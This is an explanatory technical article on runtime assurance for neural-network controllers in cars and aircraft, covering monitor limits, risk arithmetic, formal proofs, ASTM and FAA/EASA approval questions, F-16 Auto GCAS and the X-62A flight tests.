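The bound is useful only if the estimated set can be both reliable and small. Wan and colleagues' second theorem limits what any monitor can achieve. Take two states and a command that is viable in one but not in the other, such as accelerating on an empty road and accelerating towards an unlit lorry at night. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the permitted probability of certifying a flawed set when the lorry is there, and $\beta$ the probability of refusing to accelerate when the road is empty. Let $\delta$ measure how well the monitor's data distinguish the two states, from 0 if the data look identical to 1 if they always differ. Then

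$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

With the lorry present, the monitor accepts acceleration with probability at most $\bar\alpha$. By the definition of $\delta$, the probability that it accepts on the empty road is at most $\delta$ higher, so $1 - \beta \le \bar\alpha + \delta$.

If the sensors cannot detect the lorry, $\delta$ is zero, and a monitor that allows acceleration 99% of the time on an empty road also allows it 99% of the time when the lorry is there. If $\delta$ is 0.9 and the monitor may allow acceleration at most 1% of the time when the lorry is there, it must refuse acceleration at least 9% of the time on an empty road.

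More measurements help, but slowly. For one common type of sensor model, Wan and colleagues show that their upper limit on $\delta$ grows with the square root of the number of measurements. If one measurement allows a $\delta$ of at most 0.05, reaching 0.5 takes at least 100 measurements. At ten measurements per second, that takes 10 seconds, in which the car would travel 200 m. Waiting does not help if no measurement the sensors can make reveals the difference.

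Engineers can still make operation safe by ruling out the dangerous state in advance, for example by keeping the car on a fenced track. Alternatively, the monitor can accept only commands that are viable in both states, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the range of the headlights. If there are no such commands, the fallback has to take over.

### When the controller can change freely

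These results support the claim that engineers can change the primary controller without a new safety argument, as long as they leave the state estimate, the certification and the fallback unchanged. The draft reports no experiments, and its proofs depend on several conditions.

The primary controller must not be able to bypass the monitor to reach the actuators or loosen the monitor's check. A network can safely suggest a smaller set of commands, but a rule that skips the check whenever the network outputs a high confidence score lets it bypass the monitor. The analysis covers only one monitor on one path, so a car with separate monitors for steering and braking would need a new analysis.

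$\Gamma$ and $\eta$ must hold for every primary controller, which is the easiest condition to overlook. A retrained network might follow lorries more closely or take roads that face the low sun, and either could push the distance error beyond 2 m. Set-membership estimates remain valid as long as the sensor's error limits hold wherever the controller takes the car. There is no such guarantee for a conformal bound calibrated on drives with the old network, or for a switching rule trained with one primary controller.

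The monitor's perception must also stay fixed when engineers retrain the controller. Suppose the controller is a network that turns camera images into steering and acceleration. If the monitor gets its obstacles from that network's inner layers, retraining the network changes the monitor too, and engineers have to make the safety argument again. Retraining doesn't change the evidence the monitor relies on if it measures distance with its own lidar and a verified geometric method.

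## How much risk remains, and how the safety layer is approved

A safety layer with its own sensors can still fail, because its computer or brakes can malfunction and its designers' assumptions can be wrong. Before approving a vehicle, a regulator has to judge how often such failures will cause accidents and how good the evidence for that estimate is.

### Where the remaining risk comes from

The failure rates in this example are illustrative. The primary controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the safety layer fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If the two kinds of failure are independent, accidents happen at a rate of $10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}$ per hour.

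A common-cause failure is a single fault that produces the dangerous error and also disables the safety layer. A dirty camera does this if the primary controller and the safety layer both use it to look for obstacles. If 1% of the primary controller's dangerous errors have such a cause, they add $10^{-5}$ accidents per hour, a hundred times as many as independent failures cause.

Needless interventions carry a risk too, because a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway may be hit from behind. With one needless intervention per 100 hours, of which one in 10,000 does harm, they add $10^{-6}$. The total is

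$$r = \lambda\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,q] + \nu p,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous errors, $\beta$ the share of them that also disable the safety layer, $q$ the layer's failure probability per demand, $\nu$ the rate of needless interventions and $p$ the chance that one does harm.

| Source of accidents | Calculation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | $10^{-3} \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
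| Common-cause failures | $10^{-3} \times 10^{-2}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Needless interventions | $10^{-2} \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

The total accident rate is about one in 90,000 hours. Making the safety layer ten times more reliable on each demand would lower that rate by less than 1%, while cutting the common-cause share from 1% to 0.1% would lower it by about 80%. Needless interventions would then cause nearly half of the remaining accidents, and a more cautious monitor could easily cause more accidents than it prevented.

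The value of $q$ also depends on maintenance. A safety layer seldom acts, so a fault can go unnoticed for a long time. If the layer fails silently once in 100,000 hours and a self-test runs before every ten-hour trip, it is broken about 0.005% of the time. If the self-test runs only every 1,000 hours, that share rises to 0.5%, which is 50 times the failure probability assumed above.

Engineers can measure $q$ by creating demands on a test rig. About 30,000 demands without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that $q$ is no higher than one in 10,000. The common-cause share is much harder to measure. To show that it is below 1%, engineers would need to observe about 300 real dangerous errors, none of which disabled the safety layer. At the assumed rate, that would take 300,000 hours. Invented errors are a poor substitute because they leave out the shared causes that nobody has thought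 of.

With this primary controller, meeting aviation's target of one catastrophe per billion hours would require a common-cause share below one in a million. Showing that by observation would take about three billion hours, the obstacle Butler and Finelli described for software in general. The case for independence therefore has to rest mainly on the design.

The error rate $\lambda$ applies only to one version of the network. If a retrained version made a dangerous error every hour, the risk from independent failures would rise from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-4}$ per hour. Developers who want to change the network freely can't rely on a low $\lambda$, so they have to make the safety layer good enough to meet the target even if the network is constantly wrong.

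### Proving the switch and its timing

A mathematical proof can make up much of the case for the safety layer. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center prove the Simplex architecture safe. They use a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They model the machine as a hybrid program, which combines discrete steps, such as a switch between controllers, with continuous motion.

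The monitor checks a condition $M$ at least once every $\tau$ seconds and leaves the primary controller in charge while $M$ holds. The engineer also chooses a handover condition $G$, describing states the fallback can handle. To show that the machine always satisfies a safety property $S$, the engineer proves three statements.

1. At the start $S$ holds, and so does $M$ or $G$.
2. Whatever the primary controller does between two tests, $S$ continues to hold, and if $M$ stops holding then $G$ holds.
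3. From any state where $G$ holds, the fallback preserves $S$ for as long as it runs.

This is the same induction that justified looking one step ahead, except that it also covers the time between tests. Slagel and colleagues proved the general rule, so an engineer with a new vehicle needs to prove only the three statements. The engineer doesn't need to know how the primary controller works, only physical limits such as the vehicle's top speed.

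Returning control requires one more statement, that $M$ holds whenever the release condition is met. A separate rule covers recovery, but it shows only that at least one possible run gets back to a state where $M$ holds, not that every run does.

The proofs also turn the monitor's sampling rate into a design requirement. In one example, two drones fly towards each other along the same line, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. If the drones must stay a distance $D$ apart, fly at up to $V$ and can accelerate sideways at $A$, the fallback needs $\sqrt{2D/A}$ seconds to move far enough. The monitor has to switch before the gap falls to

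$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{2D/A}\right).$$

For a separation of 50 m, a top speed of 15 m/s and a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the distance is 203 m if the monitor tests every tenth of a second and 230 m if it tests every second.

Another example keeps a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular airspace. The unverified controller may fly in an inner circle, and a surrounding ring leaves room for the fallback to turn the aircraft around. The ring must be as wide as the diameter of the aircraft's turn plus the distance flown between consecutive tests. If speed is limited to 30 m/s in each of the two horizontal directions, the turn rate is 0.2 radians per second and a test runs every half second, the ring is 445 m wide. The inner circle needs a radius of at least 600 m for the return path to exist. At that minimum radius, the unverified controller can use a third of the protected area, and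 the share grows in a larger airspace.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof about a model does not show that the software on board matches the model. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industry. In their model, the aircraft turns at an exact rate in still air, and the monitor always tests on time. Someone else has to show that the real aircraft and its computer behave that way.

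Copying a result from a proof into a product can also introduce errors. In the paper's first example, one drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. The printed switching distance gets shorter as the monitor tests less often, when it should get longer. For speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² and a test once a second, the formula allows 7.5 m beyond the required separation, but the follower could close 10 m before the next test and another 10 m while braking. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since the theorem prover should reject a proof of a false claim. But an engineer who built a monitor from that formula would have an unsafe monitor that seemed to be proven safe.

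One way to connect the proof to the real machine is to generate the monitor from the proof. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives checks that compare the machine's measured behaviour with what the verified model allows. For instance, if the car brakes fully from 20 m/s, the model predicts 19.4 m/s after a tenth of a second. A reading of 19.7 m/s means that the brakes are delivering only 3 m/s², so the stopping-distance proof no longer applies. The check detects this but can't prevent the car from needing an extra 33 m to stop.

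Assume-guarantee contracts divide the safety argument among the components. Each contract states what a component guarantees and under what conditions. The 45.3 m switching distance, which allowed for sensor errors and delays, depends on contracts like these.

- The sensors promise errors of at most 2 m and 0.5 m/s, assuming adequate visibility.
- The computer promises a finished check every 0.1 s, assuming that no other program can take its processing time.
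- The brakes promise 6 m/s² after at most 0.2 s, assuming a dry road.
- The monitor promises that the car will stop in time, assuming that the other three promises hold.

A team can verify or replace its own component without examining the others if every assumption is guaranteed. No component can guarantee a dry road, so the car must either avoid wet roads or detect them and use a longer switching distance.

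Fault injection tests what happens when a component doesn't behave as promised. Engineers freeze a sensor's reading, delay the monitor, corrupt its memory or make the network command full acceleration, then record whether the car still stops and how long each step takes. These tests can expose problems that a proof rules out by assumption, such as a monitor that keeps approving commands after its distance reading has frozen. They don't show how often such faults occur in service, and they cover only the faults the engineers chose to inject.

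### The ASTM standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, sets numbered requirements for the architecture. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but allows its use for parts of crewed aircraft and for ground systems. The primary controller may be any hardware or software that lacks the evidence usually required in aviation, including car parts and products whose source code is unavailable. A human can serve as either the primary controller or the fallback.

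The input manager must condition all untrusted data, for example by rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees. It must also compare measurements with known patterns of behaviour, a step that ASTM calls dynamic consistency checking. For the car at 20 m/s, an obstacle 40 m away can't be 90 m away a tenth of a second later, so the input manager would flag that reading. Neither check would catch a lorry that the sensors never detected, because data showing an empty road would look consistent.

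The safety monitor must select exactly one source of commands at any time. If it contains several monitors, an arbitrator has to resolve conflicts between them. If several recovery functions (ASTM's term for fallback controllers) are available, the monitor needs a fixed order of priority among them. Only the monitor may control the switch. A recovery function may use only data that have passed through the input manager, and its output must be ready when the monitor selects it.

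ASTM defines two limits. Crossing the trigger threshold starts a recovery, and crossing the predefined bounds means the safety layer has failed. For the car, the threshold could be the switching distance and the bound could be contact with the obstacle. The machine may safely remain in the recovery region between these limits if the fallback can't return it to normal operation. The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

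The requirement for coverage decides where the machine may operate at all. The designer works out the set of operating points $D_{R_i}$ at which each recovery function has been shown to work, and the set $D_{M_j}$ at which each monitor has been shown to detect misbehaviour. The coverage is

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \left(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right),$$

so every operating point needs at least one monitor and at least one recovery function. If engineers have verified the car's braking on dry roads up to 30 m/s and its monitor only in daylight, the car may drive only on dry roads, in daylight, at up to 30 m/s.

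Taken literally, the formula overstates coverage because it does not require the monitor and the recovery function to address the same danger. A drone flying over hills might have a verified geofence monitor and a verified climb function but no terrain monitor. Under the formula, the hills count as covered, although nothing would trigger the climb. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, describe a stricter condition, which requires that the monitor be able to trigger a suitable recovery. A designer can meet it by working out coverage separately for each danger.

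ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent chattering, but it requires neither and gives no figures. The false-alarm rate matters because, in the illustrative calculation, needless interventions caused ten times as many accidents as independent failures of the safety layer. ASTM also advises against, but does not prohibit, using runtime assurance to compensate for a poorly designed primary controller.

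The standard fits a switch better than a safety filter. It requires the system's output to come from either the primary controller or a recovery function, but a filter outputs a corrected version of the network's command. A designer could perhaps present the filter as a recovery function that receives the network's command through the input manager, but the regulator would have to agree to that interpretation.

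ASTM lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active. FAA staff helped write the standard, and one of them contributed its example of a machine-learning autopilot. But neither their involvement nor the standard's publication by itself means that the FAA accepts it as a way to show compliance with the law.

### Which part carries the assurance level

In aviation, the more harm a failure could cause, the more rigorous development must be. The levels of rigour run from A, for catastrophic failures, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. Nagarajan and colleagues, writing while the standard was still a draft, say that if the primary controller's function would normally need level A, the runtime assurance parts that bound the controller need level A too.

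The final text instead requires the level set by the safety assessment of the whole system, and recommends basing that level on the hazard that a failure of the primary controller would create. The result will often be the same, because a safety layer that gets no help from the primary controller must meet the whole requirement. The level can be lower for less dangerous operations, such as flying a small cargo aircraft only over unpopulated land.

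Aircraft makers already have rules for dividing a requirement between components. Under ARP4754A, SAE's guideline for developing aircraft systems, if a catastrophe can happen only when two independent functions both fail, one function can be at level A and the other at level C, or both can be at level B. Neither option permits a component with no assurance. F3269 is meant for such components, so a designer who wants to use one where a failure could be catastrophic has to persuade the regulator that the safety layer is enough.

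Road vehicles have a similar scheme in ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of their electrical and electronic systems. It grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. Requirements with no safety grade are covered by ordinary quality management (QM).

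ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a grade D requirement between two redundant components in three ways.

| Grade of one component | Grade of the other |
|---|---|
| D | QM |
| C | A |
| B | B |

The split between D and QM suits a learned controller best. The network can remain at QM, and the safety layer has to meet the full requirement not to drive into the obstacle. The other two splits would require safety evidence for the network, and that evidence is very hard to produce.

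All three require components to be independent, because they lower a component's grade on the grounds that its failure alone cannot cause the accident. If two grade B components use the same camera, one camera fault can make both fail, so the camera itself has to meet grade D. Engineers must therefore analyse common causes, such as a shared power supply, and cascading failures, in which a fault in one component spreads to the other. They can't claim independence just because the components run different software.

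Splitting the requirement relaxes the rules for preventing design errors, but not the targets for random hardware failures. The standard concerns malfunctions. Other standards for automated driving address the separate problem of a network that runs exactly as built but misjudges a scene.

### Where aviation regulators stand

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) sets out the basic US approach. The FAA expects its existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned functions, but not its detailed software guidance, which relies on tracing each part of a design to a requirement. The roadmap distinguishes learned functions, which are fixed before use, from learning functions, which keep changing in service. Each new version of a learned function needs its own safety assurance. Learning functions are still a research topic, so an approach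 like Neural Simplex, which retrains the network in service, faces a harder route to approval than a fixed network.

The FAA wants to gain experience with less dangerous applications before moving to critical ones. It suggests that, on a small drone, level D may be enough for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control. Applicants and the FAA agree on criteria for each project in documents called issue papers. The roadmap estimated that harmonised methods for highly critical learned functions were three to five years away, between 2027 and 2029.

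The roadmap presents runtime assurance as a subject for research, not as an approved method. The FAA asks whether the designers built the monitor's model correctly, why the secondary system is only a backup if it can guarantee safety, and how much confidence anyone can have in that guarantee. The second question has a fairly simple answer, since a car that always brakes is safe but useless. The other two concern the safe set and the verification of the fallback, and the FAA will probably have to answer them separately for each design. The roadmap's list of industry standards that the FAA expects to build on does not include F3269.

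More recent research explores other kinds of safety argument. For example, the final report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies a framework called Overarching Properties to a learned function at level A. The framework requires evidence that the developers defined the right behaviour, that the product has that behaviour, and that anything else the product does is harmless. The FAA calls this last property innocuity and considers it the largest challenge for AI. A safety layer could also help most with innocuity, because it limits the harm from unintended behaviour. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work done between 2021 and 2024, reports that uncertainty about certification remains.

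SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing machine-learning functions. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) describes a draft limited to supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it enters service. The draft leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue and covers nothing above level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The presentation gives a target publication date of June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026.

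The new standard's limit at level C could be compatible with runtime assurance. In principle, a designer could develop the network to level C under that standard and an independent safety layer to level A, as ARP4754A allows. Much of the research on learned flight controllers uses reinforcement learning, but controllers trained that way could not use this route under the standard's first issue.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along in writing rules specifically for AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), another proposal was due in 2026. The summary of its work that EASA prepared for a September 2026 conference does not list a second proposal.

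EASA also previews its guidance in concept papers. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue for comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. A safety layer matters most in those cases, since nobody on board could take over.

The September summary contains no rule on how far an onboard monitor can reduce the evidence needed for a learned function, but it applies similar reasoning to software tools on the ground. It suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without such a check (EASA, 2026). Extending this principle to a flight controller would be a much larger step, because the check would have to finish within a fraction of a second and leave time for a recovery.

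## Use in aircraft

Since 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the primary controller, a human pilot, when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Auto GCAS has saved lives in everyday flying, but the published evidence on learned controllers comes from demonstrations and test flights.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

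Auto GCAS is a Simplex switch that simulates its fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe the elements of its cycle.

1. The system predicts the path of a recovery from the present state. The recovery is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity.
2. It compares that path with a profile of the terrain ahead, raised by a safety buffer.
3. If the two meet, it notifies the pilot and starts the recovery.
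4. It keeps control until the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain, then notifies the pilot and returns control.

The last step latches the system, but only for a few seconds at a time. Lopez reports on flight tests of an early version, in which a data cartridge held the terrain map and a model of how the aircraft responds to commands. One unit scanned the terrain, and software in the flight control computer flew the recovery.

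Monitoring is much easier here than in a car because the system has a stored map of the ground. The ground doesn't move, and surveyors have measured it in advance, so the monitor needs to track only the aircraft's position and motion. A car's monitor also relies on sensors to detect obstacles, and they can miss one, such as a stopped lorry.

Hobbs and colleagues consider the order of the requirements (do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions) critical to the system's acceptance. Under these requirements, the pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. The pilot can also choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

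### The 1.5-second criterion

In a 1995 study, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors to find out when an automatic recovery would annoy them. The pilots pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort, then rated the timing, the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre and their own anxiety. The developers used these results to set their criterion at 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still succeed.

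The height this allows depends strongly on the dive. Suppose an aircraft is diving with its wings level at speed $V$ and angle $\gamma$, and immediately pulls $n$ times the force of gravity. Its path then turns upwards at the rate $g(n - \cos\gamma)/V$ while it descends at $V\sin\gamma$. At constant speed, the height it loses before levelling out is

$$\Delta H = \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right).$$

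The table applies this to a 5g pull-up at 250 m/s. The last column adds the height lost in the preceding 1.5 seconds.

| Dive angle | Lowest height for a successful recovery | Greatest height without nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 6 m | 39 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 400 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 1,075 m |

The system can start the recovery anywhere in a band that is 190 m deep in the 30-degree dive but only 33 m deep in the 5-degree dive. A 20 m error in the terrain map takes up more than half of the 33 m band. This may be why the developers listed map accuracy under "do not interfere", and why pilots who fly low need the smaller buffers.

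### The recovery of May 2016

On 5 May 2016, a pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre, according to *Fruits of Labor* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hobbs and colleagues write that the student was turning at nearly 9g over Arizona when he passed out, and the turn became a dive. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. A warning in the cockpit repeated "altitude", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, called for a recovery three times.

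Auto GCAS began its recovery at about the time of the third call. Fighter Sweep gives the height as 8,760 ft and the speed as 652 knots, or about 1,100 ft per second. The aircraft rolled upright and pulled out less than 3,000 ft above the ground. The cockpit warning and the instructor had both given the right instruction, but the pilot could not respond.

*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that the rescue was considered the system's fourth confirmed save. The rescued pilot later met the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base in California, in an auditorium named after one of the squadron's pilots. Air Force Reserve Command reports that the auditorium's namesake and a photographer died in 2001 when their aircraft flew into the ground. The squadron's commander said that Auto GCAS could have saved them, but their jet did not have it.

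### The service record

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page with the latest official count, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's earlier announcement, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The current total may be higher.

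Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights, with no failures, by the time testing ended in 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives similar figures, about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours. If each recovery counts as an independent trial, 1,670 successes imply with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in about 560 demands. However, test pilots chose those demands and may have missed the situations in which the system is weakest.

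The official counts of saves don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent or recoveries that pilots didn't need, so they don't give a success rate. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. The saves alone cannot confirm the 98% figure, because even 11 successes in 11 emergencies would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least about 76%.

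Air Combat Command counted more than 600 F-16s equipped with the system by 2016, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says the newer F-35 began receiving it in 2019. The accounts of saves don't include total flying hours. Assuming each aircraft flew 150 hours a year, 600 aircraft would fly 90,000 hours annually. None of the published tests of learned flight controllers described below comes close to that total.

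Auto GCAS's mechanism could protect an aircraft from a bad network as well as from an unconscious pilot, since the prediction does not depend on who is flying. But two features of the system would have to change. A neural network could not have the pilot's authority to cancel a recovery or turn the system off, because it could then bypass the monitor. The 1.5-second criterion would also need new evidence, because it is based on what human pilots find comfortable. A network might routinely fly safe paths closer to the ground, and the system would then interrupt it often.

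### A network that steers on the ground

Boeing and Collins Aerospace tested a learned component on a less dangerous task, steering an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers according to that estimate.

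Collins Aerospace added three monitors that estimate the same offset without the network.

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. Collins prefers this estimate when it is available.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the position that the GPS monitor has accumulated.
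- The inertial monitor adds up measured acceleration, starting from the last good estimate, and serves when the other two are unavailable.

The order of preference makes sense because small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in sideways velocity puts the estimated position off by 3 m after a minute. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in sideways acceleration puts it off by only half a metre after ten seconds, but by 18 m after a minute. The inertial monitor is therefore accurate enough to cover a short gap, but not to guide the aircraft through a long taxi.

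A selector uses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The command depends on both the aircraft's current offset from the centreline and where the aircraft would come to rest. An aircraft moving at 10 m/s, pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline and braking at 2 m/s², needs 25 m to stop and drifts 2.2 m sideways. At 5 m/s it needs a quarter of the distance and drifts about 0.5 m. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate.

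A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. Collins uses it to decide when the aircraft can recover from a temporary slowdown or halt, and uses the other three as evidence for taking over.

Collins deliberately made a faulty network by training it only on morning images, then ran it with the time set to 16:00. The aircraft behaved unsafely without the monitors, but when they were used, the safety layer intervened to keep it safe. In another run with the monitors, a network trained only on afternoon images operated at 12:00, and the safety layer slowed or halted the aircraft when it predicted too large an offset. The project's website, Assured Autonomy, also describes the network's defect as simulated.

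These runs show that the architecture can contain a particular kind of training error. Collins's slides give neither the number of runs nor the distances from the centreline, so they do not show how reliably it contains such errors. A separate study, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), indicates the precision required. Boeing wanted TaxiNet, its network for this task, to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many of the study's 30-second simulated runs started up to 8 m away, and in those the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m in ten seconds and stay there.

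The FAA's question of why a trusted system should be only a backup also applies to the demonstration. If the GPS monitor can locate the centreline well enough to check the network, it could perhaps steer the aircraft itself. The network is most useful where GPS is poor, but the safety layer then has to rely on its weaker monitors. If the vision monitor uses the same camera as the network, low sun may cause both to fail at once. Halting is safe only if no other aircraft needs the runway, which is why Collins tried to minimise unnecessary stops.

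### A network that avoids other aircraft

The programme's next problem was avoiding other aircraft in flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a Boeing network that proposes an avoidance plan and a separate backup planner that proposes another. The safety layer predicts where each plan would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft, called the intruder, will go. It then checks whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart and selects a plan.

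The demonstration used a test aircraft and a second aircraft as the intruder. It covered encounters from different directions, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. Cofer's presentation reports no separation distances or counts of interventions. The design is more ambitious than the one for taxiing because an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, so the fallback has to find a safe path.

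Formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network also gave a reason to keep the backup. The analysis used Marabou, a program that searches for inputs on which a neural network breaks a stated rule. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turned away from the intruder, as intended. But when an oncoming intruder was at the minimum distance, the network could fail to turn away. Formal analysis can find such errors before flight, but a runtime monitor would still be needed for errors that the stated rules don't cover.

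### Machine-learning agents on the X-62A

The best-known flights of learned controllers took place on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used it to test agents, machine-learning programs that fly the aircraft in simulated combat. Agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew it against simulated opponents, according to Space War.

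The agents had trained in simulation, where they beat human pilots five times out of five. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that these early agents had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including the limits that prevent a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Flight tests followed in December 2022 and April 2023, and in September 2023 the X-62A began two weeks of mock combat against a human-piloted F-16.

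The testers increased the danger gradually. According to Edwards Air Force Base, they began with defensive manoeuvres and ended with the aircraft flying nose to nose, as close as 2,000 ft at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, the aircraft were about 1.1 seconds from meeting. A safety pilot who waited until then to judge whether the agent was making a mistake would have almost no time to correct it.

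The safety pilots could switch the agent off. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over, and FlightGlobal reports the same for the dogfighting trials. On a later flight, in May 2024, neither the safety pilot nor his passenger, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, touched the controls.

This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it is weak evidence about the fallback, which never had to act. The sample is also small. Even if no safety pilot intervened on any of 21 flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% of flights, with 95% confidence. The reports count takeovers by people but don't include how often automatic limits altered or rejected an agent's command.

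Published work describes those automatic limits only in part. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly in formation with another aircraft. Runtime assurance would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time. The test would involve only two aircraft, in daylight and with no adversary, and the team would first try every scenario in simulation. These precautions were planned for formation flying, and the dogfights may have had different ones.

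The teams also changed the software quickly, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports instead that 21 missions took place before the dogfights began. It adds that the two pilots aboard switched between agents in flight to compare them.

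Runtime assurance is supposed to permit such rapid change. But the count does not separate changes to the agents from changes to the safety layer that protected the aircraft. It therefore can't show whether the teams replaced the agents freely without changing the safety layer or had to revise and recheck both.

### A safety filter tested by human pilots

In September 2024 the X-62A tested Guardrails, the blended filter of Singletary and colleagues, with a human pilot as the primary controller. With $h$ as the predicted safety margin and $\beta$ as a tuning constant, the fallback's weight is

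$$\lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

The fallback is a level 180-degree turn away from the geofence. During five flights, pilots tried to exceed limits on load factor, altitude and position. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between the floor of 18,700 ft and the ceiling of 22,700 ft, although the pilot tried to cross both.

The harder tests combined several limits. In one, the pilot flew towards the geofence while descending towards the floor, and Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. A steady level turn at that angle requires $1/\cos 75°$, or 3.9g, just under the 4g limit also in force. At 200 m/s, the turn's radius is about 1.1 km, compared with 2.4 km at 60 degrees. A lower load limit would have made the turn wider, so the fallback would have had to start it further from the boundary.

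Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but the measured load factor sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails limited the commanded load factor, and the aircraft overshot the command because its response was more complicated than the simple delay in the model. A larger margin would address this. An overshoot that small is harmless at 4g but might not be at the aircraft's structural limit.

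Blending also left some oscillation. While the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between him and the fallback. A fallback weight that rose more sharply would have reduced the motion but taken more authority from the pilot. Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the floor, and in some tests the aircraft lost airspeed rapidly, which the filter was not designed to prevent.

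Unlike the dogfights, these tests provide direct evidence that the safety layer acts when the primary controller behaves badly. But they come from the system's developers, and Singletary runs a company that commercialises this kind of safety technology. The pilots could also disengage the filter, and one did at the end of a test.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a filter with a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A. The network had been trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given height, heading and speed. It flew the aircraft towards another, and the filter supplied the evasive manoeuvre. The simulation used a detailed model based on flight data, to check whether a filter designed on a simpler model would still work. The paper did not test the filter with a network trained for air combat.

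### Recent flights and uncrewed combat aircraft

In 2026, the X-62A still relied on test pilots aboard who could disengage the agent, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). This works for research, but not for uncrewed aircraft, because a remote operator may lose the radio link or have too little time to react.

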